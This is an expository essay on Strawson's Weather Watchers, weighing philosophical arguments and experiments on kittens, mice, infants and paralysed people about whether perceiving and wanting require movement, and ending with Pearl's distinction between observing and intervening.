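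Unlike the heap, which would contribute only raw material, the Watcher has a hope for a tree that would seem to explain why its new arms sheltered the seed. But what the hope made the arms do would depend on how a surgeon connected them. If the connections were crossed, as in the miswired thermostat, the same hope might make the arms flick the seed into the river. Nothing in the Watcher before the operation settles which it would do, so Strawson seems right that it isn't disposed to do either.

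Milligan also looks for human desires that come without dispositions to act. One example is a man whose friend has a theory that a strange substance on a distant planet is water. The man has no interest in the planet itself, but he wants his friend to be right and therefore wants the substance to be water. He need not be disposed to do anything about it, even out of frustration. This is a better example than grief, because wanting a dead friend back will probably dispose someone to act in other ways, even though he can do nothing to get her back.

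This desire seems real, but the man can act on most of his other desires. Strawson needs to show that a being could have desires even if none of them had any link with action. This example doesn't show that, because perhaps a desire can lack such a link only in someone whose other desires have one.

Strawson can answer this worry if something else makes a Watcher's state a desire. He thinks desire is tied to pleasure and displeasure, and that a reliable tendency to react with one or the other may be enough. On this view, a Watcher hopes for the tree if it would be glad to see a shoot and sorry to see the seed wash away. It would also be dismayed to see its own crossed arms throw the seed into the river. So its feelings could determine what it wants even though what it would do is undetermined.

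Roughley asks why feelings should be essential to wanting if actions are not. A man may want a cold shower for his health and expect no pleasure from it. A cleaner wants to empty an office bin because that is the job. If wanting were only a tendency to be pleased, people would also have to discover their own wants by observing themselves, whereas they usually just know them. Roughley therefore imagines Disaffected Weather Watchers, who have also lost the capacity for pleasure and displeasure. They still set standards for the weather and note whether it meets them. He thinks this could be enough for wanting, because he follows Anthony Kenny's suggestion that to want something is to have the attitude one would express by saying "let it be so".

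However, it is difficult to tell whether a Disaffected Watcher wants anything. Someone who predicts rain keeps it in mind and notes whether it comes, as someone who wants rain does. After a dry day she ought to revise her prediction, whereas someone who wants rain may go on wanting it. But someone who merely pictures rain may also go on picturing it. Being glad when it rains or sorry when it doesn't distinguishes wanting from predicting and picturing more clearly. The man in the cold shower doesn't show that someone could want things without having any feelings, because he expects to enjoy being healthy.

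An ordinary Weather Watcher has goals but cannot act on them. Rain is a success by its own standard and drought a failure, but it does nothing to bring about rain or prevent drought. It registers the weather, and its beliefs can be wrong, for instance if it expects rain and the clouds pass over, but it has no outputs for its goals to regulate. The bacterium is nearly the opposite, because it regulates its swimming, and biologists can explain this without supposing that it hopes for food.

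### The unseen back of a cup

The Watchers are supposed to see as well as want, and some philosophers think the story fails in supposing that they can see. Overgaard (2012), in *Visual perception and self-movement*, describes a white coffee cup on his desk, with writing on the far side. Strictly, he sees only the near side, yet the cup looks to him like a whole object with a back and an inside, and the desk seems to continue underneath it. Edmund Husserl, who founded phenomenology, the study of experience, thought that we see every solid object this way.

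Overgaard doubts that he adds the back of the cup in imagination. The cup looks solid even when he glances at it while thinking about something else. His desk is crowded, and imagining the hidden parts of everything on it would be an enormous task. Anyone who imagines a cup also imagines it from some angle, so the imagined cup has a hidden side too, and the same question arises about that side.

It would be hard to see an object at all if nothing about it were hidden. Suppose someone looks straight down at a cup and then slowly lowers his head. The rim first projects a circle onto his eye, then flatter and flatter ellipses. If he saw only what was visible at each moment, he would see a different thing each time, and nothing would distinguish the thing from his experience of it. To see one unchanging cup, he has to see it as having more to it than is visible now.

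Husserl and the philosopher Alva Noë both hold that the back of the cup is present to us as something available, and that we implicitly grasp how the view would change if we moved. If Overgaard leaned over the cup he would see its inside, and if he walked round it he would see the writing on the back. These changes are orderly. When he moves his head to the left, the cup shifts to the right in his view, and when he walks towards it, it fills more of his view. If he moves and the usual change doesn't follow, he sees the cup itself as moving or changing size.

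Noë (2006), in *Précis of Action in Perception*, develops this into a general theory that perceiving is "a way of acting". His model is a blind person who learns about a cluttered space by tapping her way through it. On his account, to perceive is to have a practical mastery of how movement affects stimulation, such as how a sound grows louder as one approaches its source. He contrasts this with the view that movement only puts us in a position to see, as carrying a camera puts it in a position to take a photograph. On that view, perception, thought and action could in principle occur separately, and Noë doubts that this is even conceivable. He draws some of his evidence from people wearing distorting goggles, but his thesis is the philosophical one that bodily skill is part of what perceiving is, so a creature with no such skill could not perceive, even with good eyes.

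Husserl's account, as Overgaard interprets it, is compatible with the Watchers in the rooting story. It requires a perceiver to understand what movement would reveal, and a perceiver can keep that understanding after losing the ability to move. A Watcher that had walked round the rocks in its youth could still see them as having backs. The account less easily allows this for a Watcher that had never moved.

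### Carried about, or never moved at all

Grünbaum and Overgaard (2007), in *What do Weather Watchers See?*, argued against Strawson that seeing objects in space presupposes an experience of one's own voluntary movements. They thought there was good reason to call this kind of movement agency, but that it would be wrong to call it action. Part of their argument concerned a creature that moves only when something else carries it. Such a creature would feel itself moving and see its view change, but they thought the connection between the two would seem arbitrary to it. It would have no basis for relating this journey to others it might have made and what it would have seen on them.

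Overgaard no longer accepts this argument. People can feel movements that they did not start, as when someone pushes their arm or a vehicle speeds up. They can also see that they are moving. The whole landscape streams past a train passenger, near things faster than distant ones, whereas a bird flying by changes only a small part of the view. Eye movements are an exception. If you close one eye and gently push the other with a finger, the scene seems to move.

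A creature carried in a straight line would presumably expect to keep moving and be surprised when it stopped, so it would have some idea of a movement that didn't happen. If it were carried about in enough different ways, including in circles round objects, it could learn how its view changes as it moves. It could never bring the back of a cup into view at will, and would need luck to find out whether the cup's rim had tilted or changed shape. But it could understand that the back would appear if it were carried round the cup.

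Overgaard concludes that a creature has to understand itself as able to change place, even if it has never moved by its own effort. He assumes, without defending the claim, that the creature could acquire this understanding only by having moved or been carried.

Peter Poellner thinks that even creatures with no idea of themselves as moving in any way might see their surroundings as containing objects with unseen sides. He compares the unseen sides to the past. We can think of Napoleon spending an hour over his maps before the battle of Jena, although we have no idea how to get back there to watch. Overgaard replies that the back of a cup seems to us to be there now, as part of the scene in front of us, and not out of reach as the past is.

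Overgaard allows that there may be no contradiction in a completely motionless creature having visual experiences just like ours. What he doubts is that we can make this fully intelligible to ourselves, a phrase he takes from P. F. Strawson, Galen's father. We can say that the creature sees a cup with a back, but we also need to explain what the back could be for the creature, and he thinks that the available explanations fail:

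- **The back is what would appear if the cup turned.** The creature would already have to see the cup as having other sides. Otherwise it could not distinguish a cup that turned to show its writing from a cup that had changed.
- **The back is what another observer could see.** The creature would first have to perceive other observers as things in its surroundings, which is the ability in question.
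- **The idea of unseen sides is innate.** This may be true, but Overgaard thinks that it refuses the question of what those sides are like for the creature.

His reply about the turning cup seems too quick. Suppose a cup keeps turning in a river eddy, so that the writing on it slides out of view at one edge and comes back at the other. A motionless creature could learn this pattern, and it would predict better by treating the writing as going round the back than by treating it as vanishing and forming again. It could learn at the same time that things turn and that they have backs, much as Overgaard's carried creature learns about movements and objects together.

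Two eyes would also help. If a rim eight centimetres wide faces the creature and then tips by sixty degrees, its image becomes about half as tall, as it would if the rim were squashed. But one edge of the tipped rim is about seven centimetres further away than the other, so the difference between the images in the two eyes isn't the same as for a squashed rim. Overgaard could answer that this explains only how the creature might sort its stimulation correctly, not what a cup is like for it.

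He also sometimes concludes more than his distinction allows. He writes that creatures without the required understanding cannot have visual experiences of solid objects, but his argument is about what we can make sense of. Bats find moths by echo even though people cannot fully understand what that is like for a bat. Burge would reject the stronger conclusion because he holds that automatic processes produce perceptual constancies without the animal having to understand anything about itself. So the argument from unseen sides is a good reason to think that a Watcher that never moves would see the world very differently from us, but a weaker reason to think that it could not see objects.

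### Seeing what one could do

In *Achieving Transparency*, Ward (2015) argues that perceptual experience and intentional action each require a capacity for the other. He begins with G. E. Moore's observation that when we try to attend to our sensation of blue, we seem to find only the blue. We normally attend to things through their appearances. We can also attend to the appearances themselves, as when we notice that a round rim looks elliptical from where we sit, but Ward thinks we cannot do both at once. He finds the same pattern in action. A fluent typist experiences herself as typing words, and her typing suffers if she starts attending to her finger movements.

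Ward uses skill to explain both patterns. In the film *Enter the Dragon*, Bruce Lee's character says that when he sees an opportunity he does not hit, because "it hits all by itself". He sees the opening directly, without working out that it is there, and Ward thinks he can do this only because he is able to exploit it. His blow is also skilful only because he can see when it is called for, and the same movement caused by a muscle spasm would show no skill. Ward generalises from such cases that an appearance directly reveals a situation to someone because it makes her ready to act in a way that suits the situation.

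A Watcher would miss the openings that Lee sees. But a skating judge who has never been able to skate may still see at once that a jump fell short of a full turn, because she has watched thousands of jumps. A Watcher could learn in the same way to see that a cloud will bring rain. Ward might reply that the judge is ready to do something, namely give a low mark. But if readiness to form a judgment or a hope also counts, a Watcher has that too, and the two kinds of capacity could depend on each other without any movement of the body. If only readiness to move the body counts, the examples of the fighter and the typist are not enough to show that all perceiving depends on it. Ward himself raises the possibility that his examples merely reflect how bad we are at attending to two things at once.

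### Watchers with only smell, warmth or sound

If a Watcher's only sense were smell, or a sense of warmth on its bark, nothing it sensed would have an unseen side. The argument from unseen sides would then not apply, and the Watcher would not need to have moved. But this is partly because it might not be perceiving objects at all. Noë makes a similar point about a fog so thick that one sees uniform whiteness in every direction. Light still reaches the eyes, but one is in effect blind. Ward also allows that with a uniform field of colour there may be no difference between attending to an appearance and attending to a thing. A Watcher that felt only warmth might be in a similar condition all its life, unable to tell whether the sun had come out or it had a fever.

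Losing its sight would affect its desires much less. It could still enjoy the warmth, want it to last and be sorry when it faded. If it could think about such things as mornings, it could also have mistaken beliefs, such as taking the warmth of a forest fire for the arrival of morning. Strawson's case against neobehaviourism needs only a being that feels and wants but cannot act, so he could have made it without the sky, the seed and the river.

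Hearing falls somewhere in between. A Watcher with two ears could tell roughly where a sound came from, because the sound would reach one ear slightly before the other. If thunder grew louder, the Watcher might not know whether the storm was approaching or strengthening, and it could not walk towards the storm to find out. Noë would say the Watcher lacked the practical knowledge needed to hear sounds as located in the world.

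Yet sounds can be present without being heard, much as the back of the cup is present without being seen. Suppose thunder drowns out a brook for a few seconds. The Watcher might hear the brook as continuing throughout, because it expects to hear the brook again as soon as the thunder stops. The brook is then available in a sense that involves no movement by the listener. Overgaard could object that a brook that stopped and started again would sound the same. It might on a single occasion, but a Watcher that had heard many storms could learn that loud noises regularly cover quiet ones, which then come back.

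### What a functionalist can accept

Functionalists hold that a state is a desire or a belief because of what typically causes it and what it typically causes. Roughley points out that wanting something typically has many effects besides trying to get it. Someone who wants rain may check the forecast, talk about rain, notice dark clouds more readily, daydream about a downpour, and feel pleased when it comes. A Watcher would not check, talk or try, but it could still notice, daydream and be pleased. In David Lewis's version of functionalism, these effects are characteristic of a state but not necessary to it, so a functionalist like him can accept that Watchers are possible. A functionalist who holds that desires must cause action would have to reject them, and Roughley thinks David Armstrong came close to holding this view.

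Accepting Weather Watchers creates a problem for functionalists, who usually rely on behaviour to tell opposite desires apart. A Watcher that dreads rain and one that longs for it both notice dark clouds and keep imagining a downpour, but only the first is sorry when the rain comes. The functionalist then has to explain what makes a state pleasure rather than displeasure. The natural explanation is that pleasure makes us seek more of its cause, but a Watcher cannot seek more of anything in its surroundings.

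If a Watcher can direct its own attention, its pleasure might make it return to thoughts of rain, and its displeasure might make it try to think of something else. A functionalist could use these effects to tell pleasure from displeasure. This would be much harder if the Watcher were also passive in its own mind, and its thoughts and feelings simply followed one another. Strawson can say that pleasure and displeasure feel different to such a Watcher, and that this is enough to distinguish them. A functionalist who gave the same answer would be conceding that a state's role does not fully determine what kind of state it is.

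## Passively moved kittens and paralysed people: what perception needs from movement

Strawson's Weather Watchers are imaginary, but researchers have studied kittens that other kittens carried about, people whose muscles a drug had paralysed, and people born without hands. What these cases show depends on how perception is supposed to need movement. A fire needs a spark to start it and air to keep it going, and rapid burning is part of what a fire is. Movement could matter to perception in any of the same ways:

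- **Developmental dependence:** an animal must have moved in order to become able to perceive.
- **Sustaining dependence:** an animal must go on moving, or its perception fades.
- **Constitutive dependence:** movement, or skill in moving, is part of what perceiving is.

An adult who still sees after losing all movement is evidence against sustaining dependence, the idea that sight requires continued movement. But she may have learned to see through years of crawling and walking. Similarly, a kitten that had to walk to learn to see might still see after permanently losing the ability to walk.

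### Kittens in a carousel

The psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein reported the best-known experiment on development in *Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior* (1963). They used ten pairs of kittens. Eight pairs lived in darkness until one kitten in each pair was strong enough to pull the other, at eight to twelve weeks old. The other two pairs had already spent some hours a day in the light, in holders that stopped them from walking.

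Each pair then spent three hours a day inside a cylinder with striped walls, where a bar turned on a central post. The active kitten wore a harness at one end of the bar and could walk round and turn. The passive kitten sat in a small gondola at the other end, and a linkage gave it the same movements. Since the walls looked much the same everywhere, both kittens received nearly the same changing patterns of light, but only the active kitten's steps produced the changes.

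Held and Hein then used three main tests. They lowered each kitten towards a table to see whether it would stretch out its paws before touching the edge, as normal kittens do. They moved an object quickly towards the kitten's face to see whether it blinked. They also put the kitten on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a patterned surface just below one half and far below the other. Every active kitten stepped down on the shallow side in all twelve trials. The passive kittens chose the deep side about as often as the shallow one, and they did not blink or stretch out their paws. Their pupils reacted to light and their eyes followed moving objects, so they were not blind. After 48 hours free to run about in a lit room, the passive kittens from the eight dark-reared pairs stretched out their paws normally and chose the shallow side.

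Either the passive kittens did not see depth, or they saw it but had not learned to use it, as someone who has never driven may see a bend in the road and still steer badly. The quick recovery fits the second explanation, though two days of freedom might also be enough for a kitten to learn to see depth. In 1967 Hein and Held reared kittens in collars that hid their own forelegs from them. These kittens stretched out their paws towards a solid surface, but when the surface had gaps they could not aim for the solid parts. They evidently saw that a surface was approaching but could not guide their paws. Kittens that have lived in darkness recover visuomotor skills and sharp vision on very different timetables, which suggests that different groups of neurons support the two.

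The passive kittens could also turn their heads, shift their eyes and move their legs while in the gondola. They lacked only the link between walking and what they saw, so even on the first explanation, the experiment does not show what would happen to a kitten that had never moved.

A kitten that rides past the same stripes for hours also has little reason to look at them. Richard Walk, who had earlier written about attention in *Attentional factors in depth perception* (1979), tested with two colleagues in 1988 whether inattention could explain the passive kittens' results. They restrained dark-reared kittens but gave them something interesting to watch, toy cars running round a track. These kittens later avoided the deep side of a visual cliff, although they had never walked around in the light. Perhaps the passive kittens on the carousel had lacked a reason to pay attention, and walking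 helps mainly because it gives a kitten one.

In a 1970 experiment, Hein, Held and a colleague let kittens use one eye while walking and the other while someone moved them passively. The kittens avoided the drop when using the first eye but not when using the second. Fear or general ill health cannot explain a difference between two eyes of one animal. Boredom still could, but only if the kittens paid less attention whenever they were riding. Even so, Walk's result doesn't show that a kitten could learn to see depth while doing nothing, because a kitten that watches a toy car follows it with its eyes.

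### Mice whose running changed nothing

A newer experiment gave both animals the same freedom to move. Attinger (2018), in *Visuomotor Coupling Shapes a Sensorimotor Circuit in Mouse Cortex for Visual Flow*, presents this work, which he published with Bo Wang and Georg Keller in 2017. They reared mice in darkness from birth. From the age of 32 days, the mice had six two-hour sessions over twelve days in a virtual corridor with striped walls, where they ran on a ball with their heads fixed in place. The mice trained in pairs, and one mouse's running controlled both corridors. The other mouse saw exactly the same stripes and ran about as much, but its running did not affect what it saw.

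Afterwards the team recorded 2,259 neurons in the visual cortex of nine coupled mice and 2,104 in nine uncoupled ones. During these recordings every mouse controlled its own corridor, except that the stripes sometimes froze for a second while it ran. About 38 per cent of the neurons in the coupled mice responded to the freeze, against 20 per cent in the uncoupled mice. The team also replayed the same images and looked at responses to the freezes when the mice were standing still. As a population, the neurons of the coupled mice hardly responded to these replayed freezes, while those of the uncoupled mice responded as strongly as they had during running. So the neurons of the coupled mice responded to a conflict between running and seeing, whereas those of the uncoupled mice mostly responded to the stripes stopping.

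Attinger explains the conflict signal as a subtraction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that running adds 10 to a neuron's input and moving stripes subtract 10. While the mouse runs normally, the total is 0 and the neuron is quiet. If the stripes freeze, the total rises to 10 and the neuron fires. If the mouse stands still while a replay freezes, the total rises only from −10 to 0, so the neuron stays quiet. The team tested the subtracting half of this explanation in normally reared mice. When they used light to switch on a class of inhibitory neurons that respond strongly to moving stripes, the conflict signal disappeared. When they switched these neurons off, it grew.

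In uncoupled mice, the neurons that were more active during running also tended to be more active when the stripes moved, so the two inputs could not cancel each other out. Yet the visual cortex responded about equally in both groups when the stripes started to move. The mice had not needed to control what they saw to develop these ordinary visual responses.

The conflict signal matters to perception because an animal has to distinguish changes it causes from changes in its surroundings. *E. coli* cannot make this distinction. A mouse that had never learned how running changes its view might have had the same difficulty in a moving corridor, but if so, the difficulty was brief. Uncoupled mice learned to steer through a virtual space in six one-hour sessions, as coupled mice did, and mice from both groups learned to report freezes in three to five sessions. After about eight days with normal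 experience, the two groups' responses had become similar, partly because those of the coupled mice had shrunk.

Later studies in the same line of research more sharply separate seeing from controlling what one sees. *Functional correlates of immediate early gene expression in mouse visual cortex* describes mice that spent their first forty days in darkness, then saw for the first time, and only later saw a scene that followed their running. Both the first sight and the first control changed how their visual neurons responded. Widmer and colleagues (2022) likewise describe responses to conflict between movement and vision as emerging only after a mouse first experiences the normal coupling of the two. Vision without this coupling was therefore enough to change the cortex, though none of these mice lacked all control over their view, because their eyes could still move.

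### Babies who have hardly moved

Since Hermann von Helmholtz in the nineteenth century, some theorists have argued that an inexperienced baby could not tell its own motion from an object's, because both make images slide across the retina. Kellman, Gleitman and Spelke (1987) found that babies of sixteen weeks, who cannot yet crawl, do distinguish the two. They used a rod whose middle was hidden behind a block. When such a rod moves from side to side, so that its two ends move together, babies treat it as one object, and later they look longer at two short pieces than at a whole rod. When the rod stayed still and a moving chair carried the baby, the ends also shifted in the baby's view, but the baby didn't use this shift to join them up.

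By sixteen weeks, babies have had plenty of time to learn from moving their eyes and head. Alan Slater and colleagues therefore tested babies about two days old in *Size Constancy at Birth* (1990). They showed each baby one cube at several distances, so that the size of its image on the retina kept changing. Then they showed the same cube together with a cube of another size, at distances that made the two images equally large. The babies looked longer at the new cube, as babies usually do with new things, so they had apparently taken in the real size of the first one.

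For Burge, constancies of this kind are enough for perception. In two days of sleepy looking, a baby has little chance to discover how its own movements change what it sees, so at least one constancy probably doesn't require that discovery. The evidence from newborns leaves some questions about development open, because they had already moved in the womb, though not in the light, and researchers inferred what they saw only from where they chose to look.

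### Awake and fully paralysed

In 1947 the anaesthetist Scott Smith let his colleagues paralyse him with d-tubocurarine, a purified form of the arrow poison curare. The drug blocks signals from nerves to muscles. Doctors wanted to know whether it also dulled the mind, because otherwise a surgeon might operate on a patient who was awake but unable to show it. His colleagues gave him about two and a half times the dose that stops breathing and kept him alive with artificial ventilation. When he recovered, he could describe what they had said and done. His experience was also evidence against the behaviourist John B. Watson's suggestion that thinking consists of tiny movements of the throat and other muscles.

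Smith was only one subject, but Whitham, Fitzgibbon and colleagues (2011), in *Visual experiences during paralysis*, note that later experiments with curare and a second drug had similar results. They also paralysed six volunteers. Electrodes confirmed that the muscles of the head and around the eyes were inactive, and an investigator held up the volunteers' eyelids with a soft probe. All six later said that their vision had seemed normal, except that one saw parts of the scene fade and another's contact lenses had slipped.

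In the light, the volunteers then tried to turn their eyes to one investigator's face on the left and then to another's on the right. The room seemed to move for only one of them. Four felt that they saw each face as clearly as if they were looking straight at it, although it was still at the edge of their vision. This clarity was at least partly an illusion. When the investigators held up a printed sentence to three later volunteers, one could read only a few words in the middle, another could read nothing, and the third was the one whose contact lens had slipped. So people who cannot move at all can be wrong about what they see, or at least about how clearly they see it.

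In darkness, with one small light straight ahead, four of the six paralysed volunteers saw the light move in the direction they were trying to look. The usual explanation is that the brain keeps a copy of each command it sends to the eyes. When you look left, the image of the room slides across your retina, but the brain uses the copy to account for the slide, so the room seems still. If you push your eye with a finger, the image slides without a command, and the room seems to move. In a paralysed person who tries to look left, there is a command but the image does not slide. The brain treats the eye as having turned left, and because the light is still in the centre of view, it seems to have moved left too. Whitham and colleagues suggest that in a lit room, the sight of the whole unmoving scene overrode the command in five of the six volunteers.

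Three volunteers used this illusion to draw. By trying to look in different directions, they made the light appear to trace circles, triangles and a spiral, though one who tried to sign his name found that the light jerked too far for small letters. The volunteers could succeed or fail at what they were doing, but the real light didn't move and nothing else in the room changed. They are the nearest human equivalents of Watzl's motionless listener. Although paralysed, they could draw with their attention, so they were clearly not mentally passive.

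The volunteers were familiar with the research, they described their experiences only after sedation and recovery, and their eyes had been still for minutes, not months. Despite these limits, the experiment is strong evidence that seeing does not require moving at the same time. Touch and hearing do not seem to require it either. Loughlin's *Sensorimotor knowledge and the radical alternative* repeats the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa's example of a 74-year-old woman who was accidentally awake but paralysed during an operation. She felt the surgeon cut into her abdomen, and she remembered hearing that the tumours would be difficult to remove.

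### Why a still image fades

The partial fading that one volunteer reported is known to happen when an image stays on one spot of the retina. Normally the eyes drift and jump slightly, even when people stare at a point. From the 1950s, researchers used tightly fitting contact lenses to cancel out the effect of these movements and hold an image still on the retina. Coppola and Purves write in *The extraordinarily rapid disappearance of entoptic images* that such images usually fade within a few seconds to a minute or more. The shadows of the eye's own blood vessels, which always fall in the same place, disappear even faster, so people rarely notice them. Coppola and Purves conclude that eye movements are essential to sustained vision of the outside world.

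That seems too strong as a claim about everything an eye might see. The retina needs changing light, but something other than the eye's own movement can supply the change. A stabilised image reappears when an experimenter makes it flicker or moves it across the retina. A bird flying past a motionless eye also changes the light that reaches it. A Weather Watcher with fixed eyes might therefore lose sight of the two rocks within a minute but go on seeing the river and the clouds. The paralysed volunteers probably kept most of their view because investigators moved about in front of them and the ventilator gently rocked their bodies, though nobody measured this.

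Eye movements also help people see fine detail, besides preventing images from fading. In *Miniature Eye Movements Enhance Fine Spatial Detail* (2007), Michele Rucci and colleagues showed people faint striped patterns for about a second, which was too short for the patterns to fade. Cancelling the effect of small eye movements made it harder to tell which way fine stripes were tilted, but made little difference with broad stripes. A motionless observer would probably see less fine detail rather than nothing at all.

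Iain Gilchrist, Valerie Brown and John Findlay described a natural case in *Saccades without Eye Movements* (1997). Their patient, a university student, had been unable to move her eyes since birth because fibrous tissue had replaced the muscles that turn them. She still read at a normal speed and had few complaints about her vision. She managed this by moving her head in quick jumps with pauses between them, much as other people move their eyes.

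Her case also bears on development. In a later report on kittens with immobilised eyes, Hein suggested that eye movement might be the innate link from which the rest of visual coordination develops. He had found that kittens learn to guide their walking by sight before they learn to guide their paws, which raised the question of whether something else had to come before walking. If eye movement were strictly necessary for people, this student should have had great difficulty seeing or reaching for things. But her case does not show that vision can develop without any movement, because she found another way to produce the same kind of change. Perhaps vision needs some way of sampling a scene, but no particular muscle to do it.

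### Skills that paralysis leaves intact

The philosopher Jesse Prinz objects to the sensorimotor theory of Noë and Kevin O'Regan, which makes practical knowledge of how movement changes sensation part of perceiving. He points out that people still perceive after spinal injuries, paralysis of the eye muscles and damage to various brain areas that control action. Loughlin answers by following the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro in separating two versions of the theory. On the strong version, perceiving requires moving at the time, and cases of paralysis refute it. On the weak version, perceiving requires only knowledge gained from past movement, which paralysed people keep, as would a Weather Watcher that had walked about when it was young.

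This reply succeeds against Prinz's examples, but it makes the theory harder to test and perhaps less interesting. Ned Block objects that a history of movement may explain how someone came to see, but not be part of what her seeing is. Andy Clark raises a similar objection about a device that Paul Bach-y-Rita built for blind people, in which a head-worn camera controls an array of vibrators on the skin. After moving about with it for a while, users stop noticing the vibrations and begin to report objects in front of them. Clark accepts that movement trains the brain to do this, but thinks the trained brain might no longer need it. Loughlin considers Block's objection the most serious and concludes that the weak version is vulnerable to it.

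That conclusion may be premature, because the weak version is ambiguous. It could mean that a perceiver must once have moved, or that she must now be using what moving taught her. Suppose a man learned Finnish by talking to his neighbours and is now listening silently to the radio. His conversations are in the past, but his knowledge of Finnish is still part of what makes him understand the broadcast. Practical knowledge of movement could be part of seeing in the same way. Block's objection works against the first reading but does not rule out the second.

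On the second reading, however, perception depends on knowledge that a motionless person has in her brain now, and in principle it shouldn't matter how the knowledge got there. A being born with it could perceive without ever having moved. The theory would then be an interesting account of what perceivers know, but it would no longer exclude pure observers.

Loughlin prefers a more radical theory, which he draws from Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin. Hutto holds that perceivers do not need practical knowledge, and that their experience depends on facts about their bodies and what they are actively engaged in. For example, someone can find that an object looks different in dim light without having known how its look would change. The theory does not have to explain where practical knowledge is stored, but the paralysed volunteers are again a problem, because their bodies were not engaged in anything.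 The theory can include them if it counts their attention and their attempts to look as engagement, but it would then also include a Weather Watcher that turned its attention from the river to the sky.

### People who never had the skill

Defenders of the view that perception needs movement can say that paralysed adults learned to perceive before they were paralysed, so a fairer test needs people who never had the relevant skill. Some psychologists hold that people recognise what someone else's hands are doing by simulating the same movement in their own motor system. In *Typical Action Perception and Interpretation without Motor Simulation* (2016), Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza tested this with people born with no upper limbs or severely shortened ones, who had never been able to make the movements in question. In eight experiments, these people recognised, predicted and remembered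 hand and arm actions about as well as other people, with some variation between individuals.

The same two researchers and Michael Andres found something similar for faces in *Efficient Recognition of Facial Expressions Does Not Require Motor Simulation* (2020). They tested eleven people with congenital facial paralysis, who had never been able to smile or frown normally. Several had difficulty with some of the tests, but others did as well as people without paralysis. The good performers matter more to the argument than the average, because nobody in the group could have done well if recognising a smile required being able to make one. Poor results could come from problems with eyesight or other effects of the condition.

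These results refute the idea that seeing a particular action requires the ability to perform it. They are weaker evidence against Noë and O'Regan, whose theory concerns how things look as the perceiver moves. A woman born without arms still knows how a hand looks as she walks round it. Many people born without arms also handle things skilfully with their feet, and someone might argue that this is how they understand grasping, although the movements are quite different.

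Spinal muscular atrophy is an inherited disease that destroys the nerve cells that control muscles. Children with its second most severe common form may sit but never walk. James Rivière and Roger Lécuyer studied young children with this form in *Spatial Cognition in Young Children with Spinal Muscular Atrophy* (2002). Although these children had not explored rooms by crawling or walking, they found hidden objects about as well as healthy children did. So keeping track of places does not seem to require having walked between them.

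Results for the severe form are less encouraging. In *Matching Pairs Difficulty in Children with Spinal Muscular Atrophy Type I* (2017), Graziela Polido and colleagues had children choose matching pictures or symbols on a screen with their gaze, and the children with the disease did worse than healthy children. This doesn't show that they saw worse, because they had also had far less ordinary schooling and play, and many such children depend on a ventilator. The test was possible only because the disease largely spares the eye muscles, so even these children had spent their lives choosing where to look.

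### The movements that nobody has removed

The evidence counts heavily against the view that perceiving requires moving at the same time, at least for periods of minutes. It also shows that vision can develop without walking, hands or movable eyes, as long as the perceiver can move something else. It leaves open a weaker claim about development, that a perceiver must at some time have been able to move something and notice the difference.

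Vision survives the loss of each kind of movement, but this doesn't show that it would survive the loss of all of them, because the remaining kinds may compensate for the lost one. The student with immobile eyes managed because she could move her head, and a child who cannot move her head or walk can still move her eyes. The newborns in Slater's experiment are better evidence that vision could survive without any movement, because they had done so little in the light, but they too could choose where to look.

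No subject in these studies was a pure observer from birth. To produce one, researchers would have to paralyse an animal before it first moved in the womb and keep it alive. It might still send commands to its muscles, as the volunteers did when they tried to look left. Those commands could affect what it saw, so researchers would also have to silence the parts of the brain that issue them, which might damage its vision.

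Researchers would then have to find out what the animal perceived. Smith and the volunteers could talk once the drug wore off, the babies looked longer at what was new to them, and the kittens stepped down on one side or the other. An animal that had never moved could do none of these things. Researchers could instead record its visual cortex and look for activity that tracked a cube's real size rather than the size of its image on the retina. Such activity would be good evidence that the animal had at least one perceptual constancy without ever having acted. Failing to find it would be hard to interpret, because years without movement can damage a nervous system even if perception itself doesn't require movement.

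## A learner that watches but never intervenes

An animal that had never moved might still see the real size of a cube, but it would not know from this what would happen if somebody pushed the cube. Suppose a machine with no outputs reads two switches, X and Y, once a minute. Each is on half the time, and they agree in 90 per cent of the readings. The machine soon learns to predict one from the other, so when X is on, it expects Y to be on with probability 0.9.

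These readings do not show how the switches are connected. Perhaps chance sets X every minute and Y copies it nine times out of ten, or chance sets Y and X copies it at the same rate. Both might also copy a hidden timer, each correctly about 94.7 per cent of the time, which would again make them agree in 90 per cent of the readings.

The difference appears only when something intervenes, meaning it sets a variable from outside instead of observing its value. The table shows what happens if a visitor turns on one of the switches by hand.

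| Connection | Agreement in ordinary readings | Probability that Y is on after the visitor sets X on | Probability that X is on after the visitor sets Y on |
|---|---|---|---|
| X drives Y | 90% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Y drives X | 90% | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| A hidden timer drives both | 90% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes P(Y | X) for the probability of Y given that one sees X, and P(Y | do(X)) for its probability when something sets X. *Directed Information* (2026) uses a hidden common cause to show that the two can differ.

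More readings would not help. Each toss shifted the coin machine's odds, but here every reading is equally probable under all three connections, so even after a million readings the machine should give each connection the same probability it did at the start.

The readings do set some limits. In 50 of every 100 occasions, X would have been on anyway, so setting it on changes nothing. Y is also on in 45 of those 50. In the other 50 occasions, Y might always be on after someone sets X on, or it might never be. The probability that Y is on after someone sets X on therefore lies between 0.45 and 0.95. This range still allows X to have a large effect on Y, no effect, or even a slightly negative one.

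### Seeing, doing and imagining

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) prove in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that the two switches are typical. They describe a system with a structural causal model, which gives a rule for how each variable depends on the others and on background factors. An intervention replaces one rule with a fixed value and leaves the other rules unchanged. Pearl distinguishes three levels of question about a system, roughly seeing, doing and imagining. A doctor might ask what a symptom indicates about a disease (seeing), whether aspirin would cure a headache (doing), and whether aspirin was the reason yesterday's headache went away (imagining).

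By their theorem, for almost every structural causal model, another produces exactly the same observations but gives some intervention a different effect. "Almost every" here means that the exceptions make up a share of zero, as a single point does on a line. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, reach a similar result using a different definition of rarity. Observation therefore nearly always leaves some causal questions open, however much data or computing power the observer has, though the theorem does not imply that it leaves all of them open.

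An invented example from Bareinboim and colleagues shows how badly observation can mislead. A quarter of patients have a hidden trait that lets them survive if they take a certain drug. Only these patients show a particular symptom, and the symptom influences who gets the drug. Because the doctors are good at choosing patients it helps, the survival rate among observed patients is 43 percentage points higher with the drug than without it. But if everyone were given the drug, 25 per cent would survive, against 40 per cent if nobody took it.

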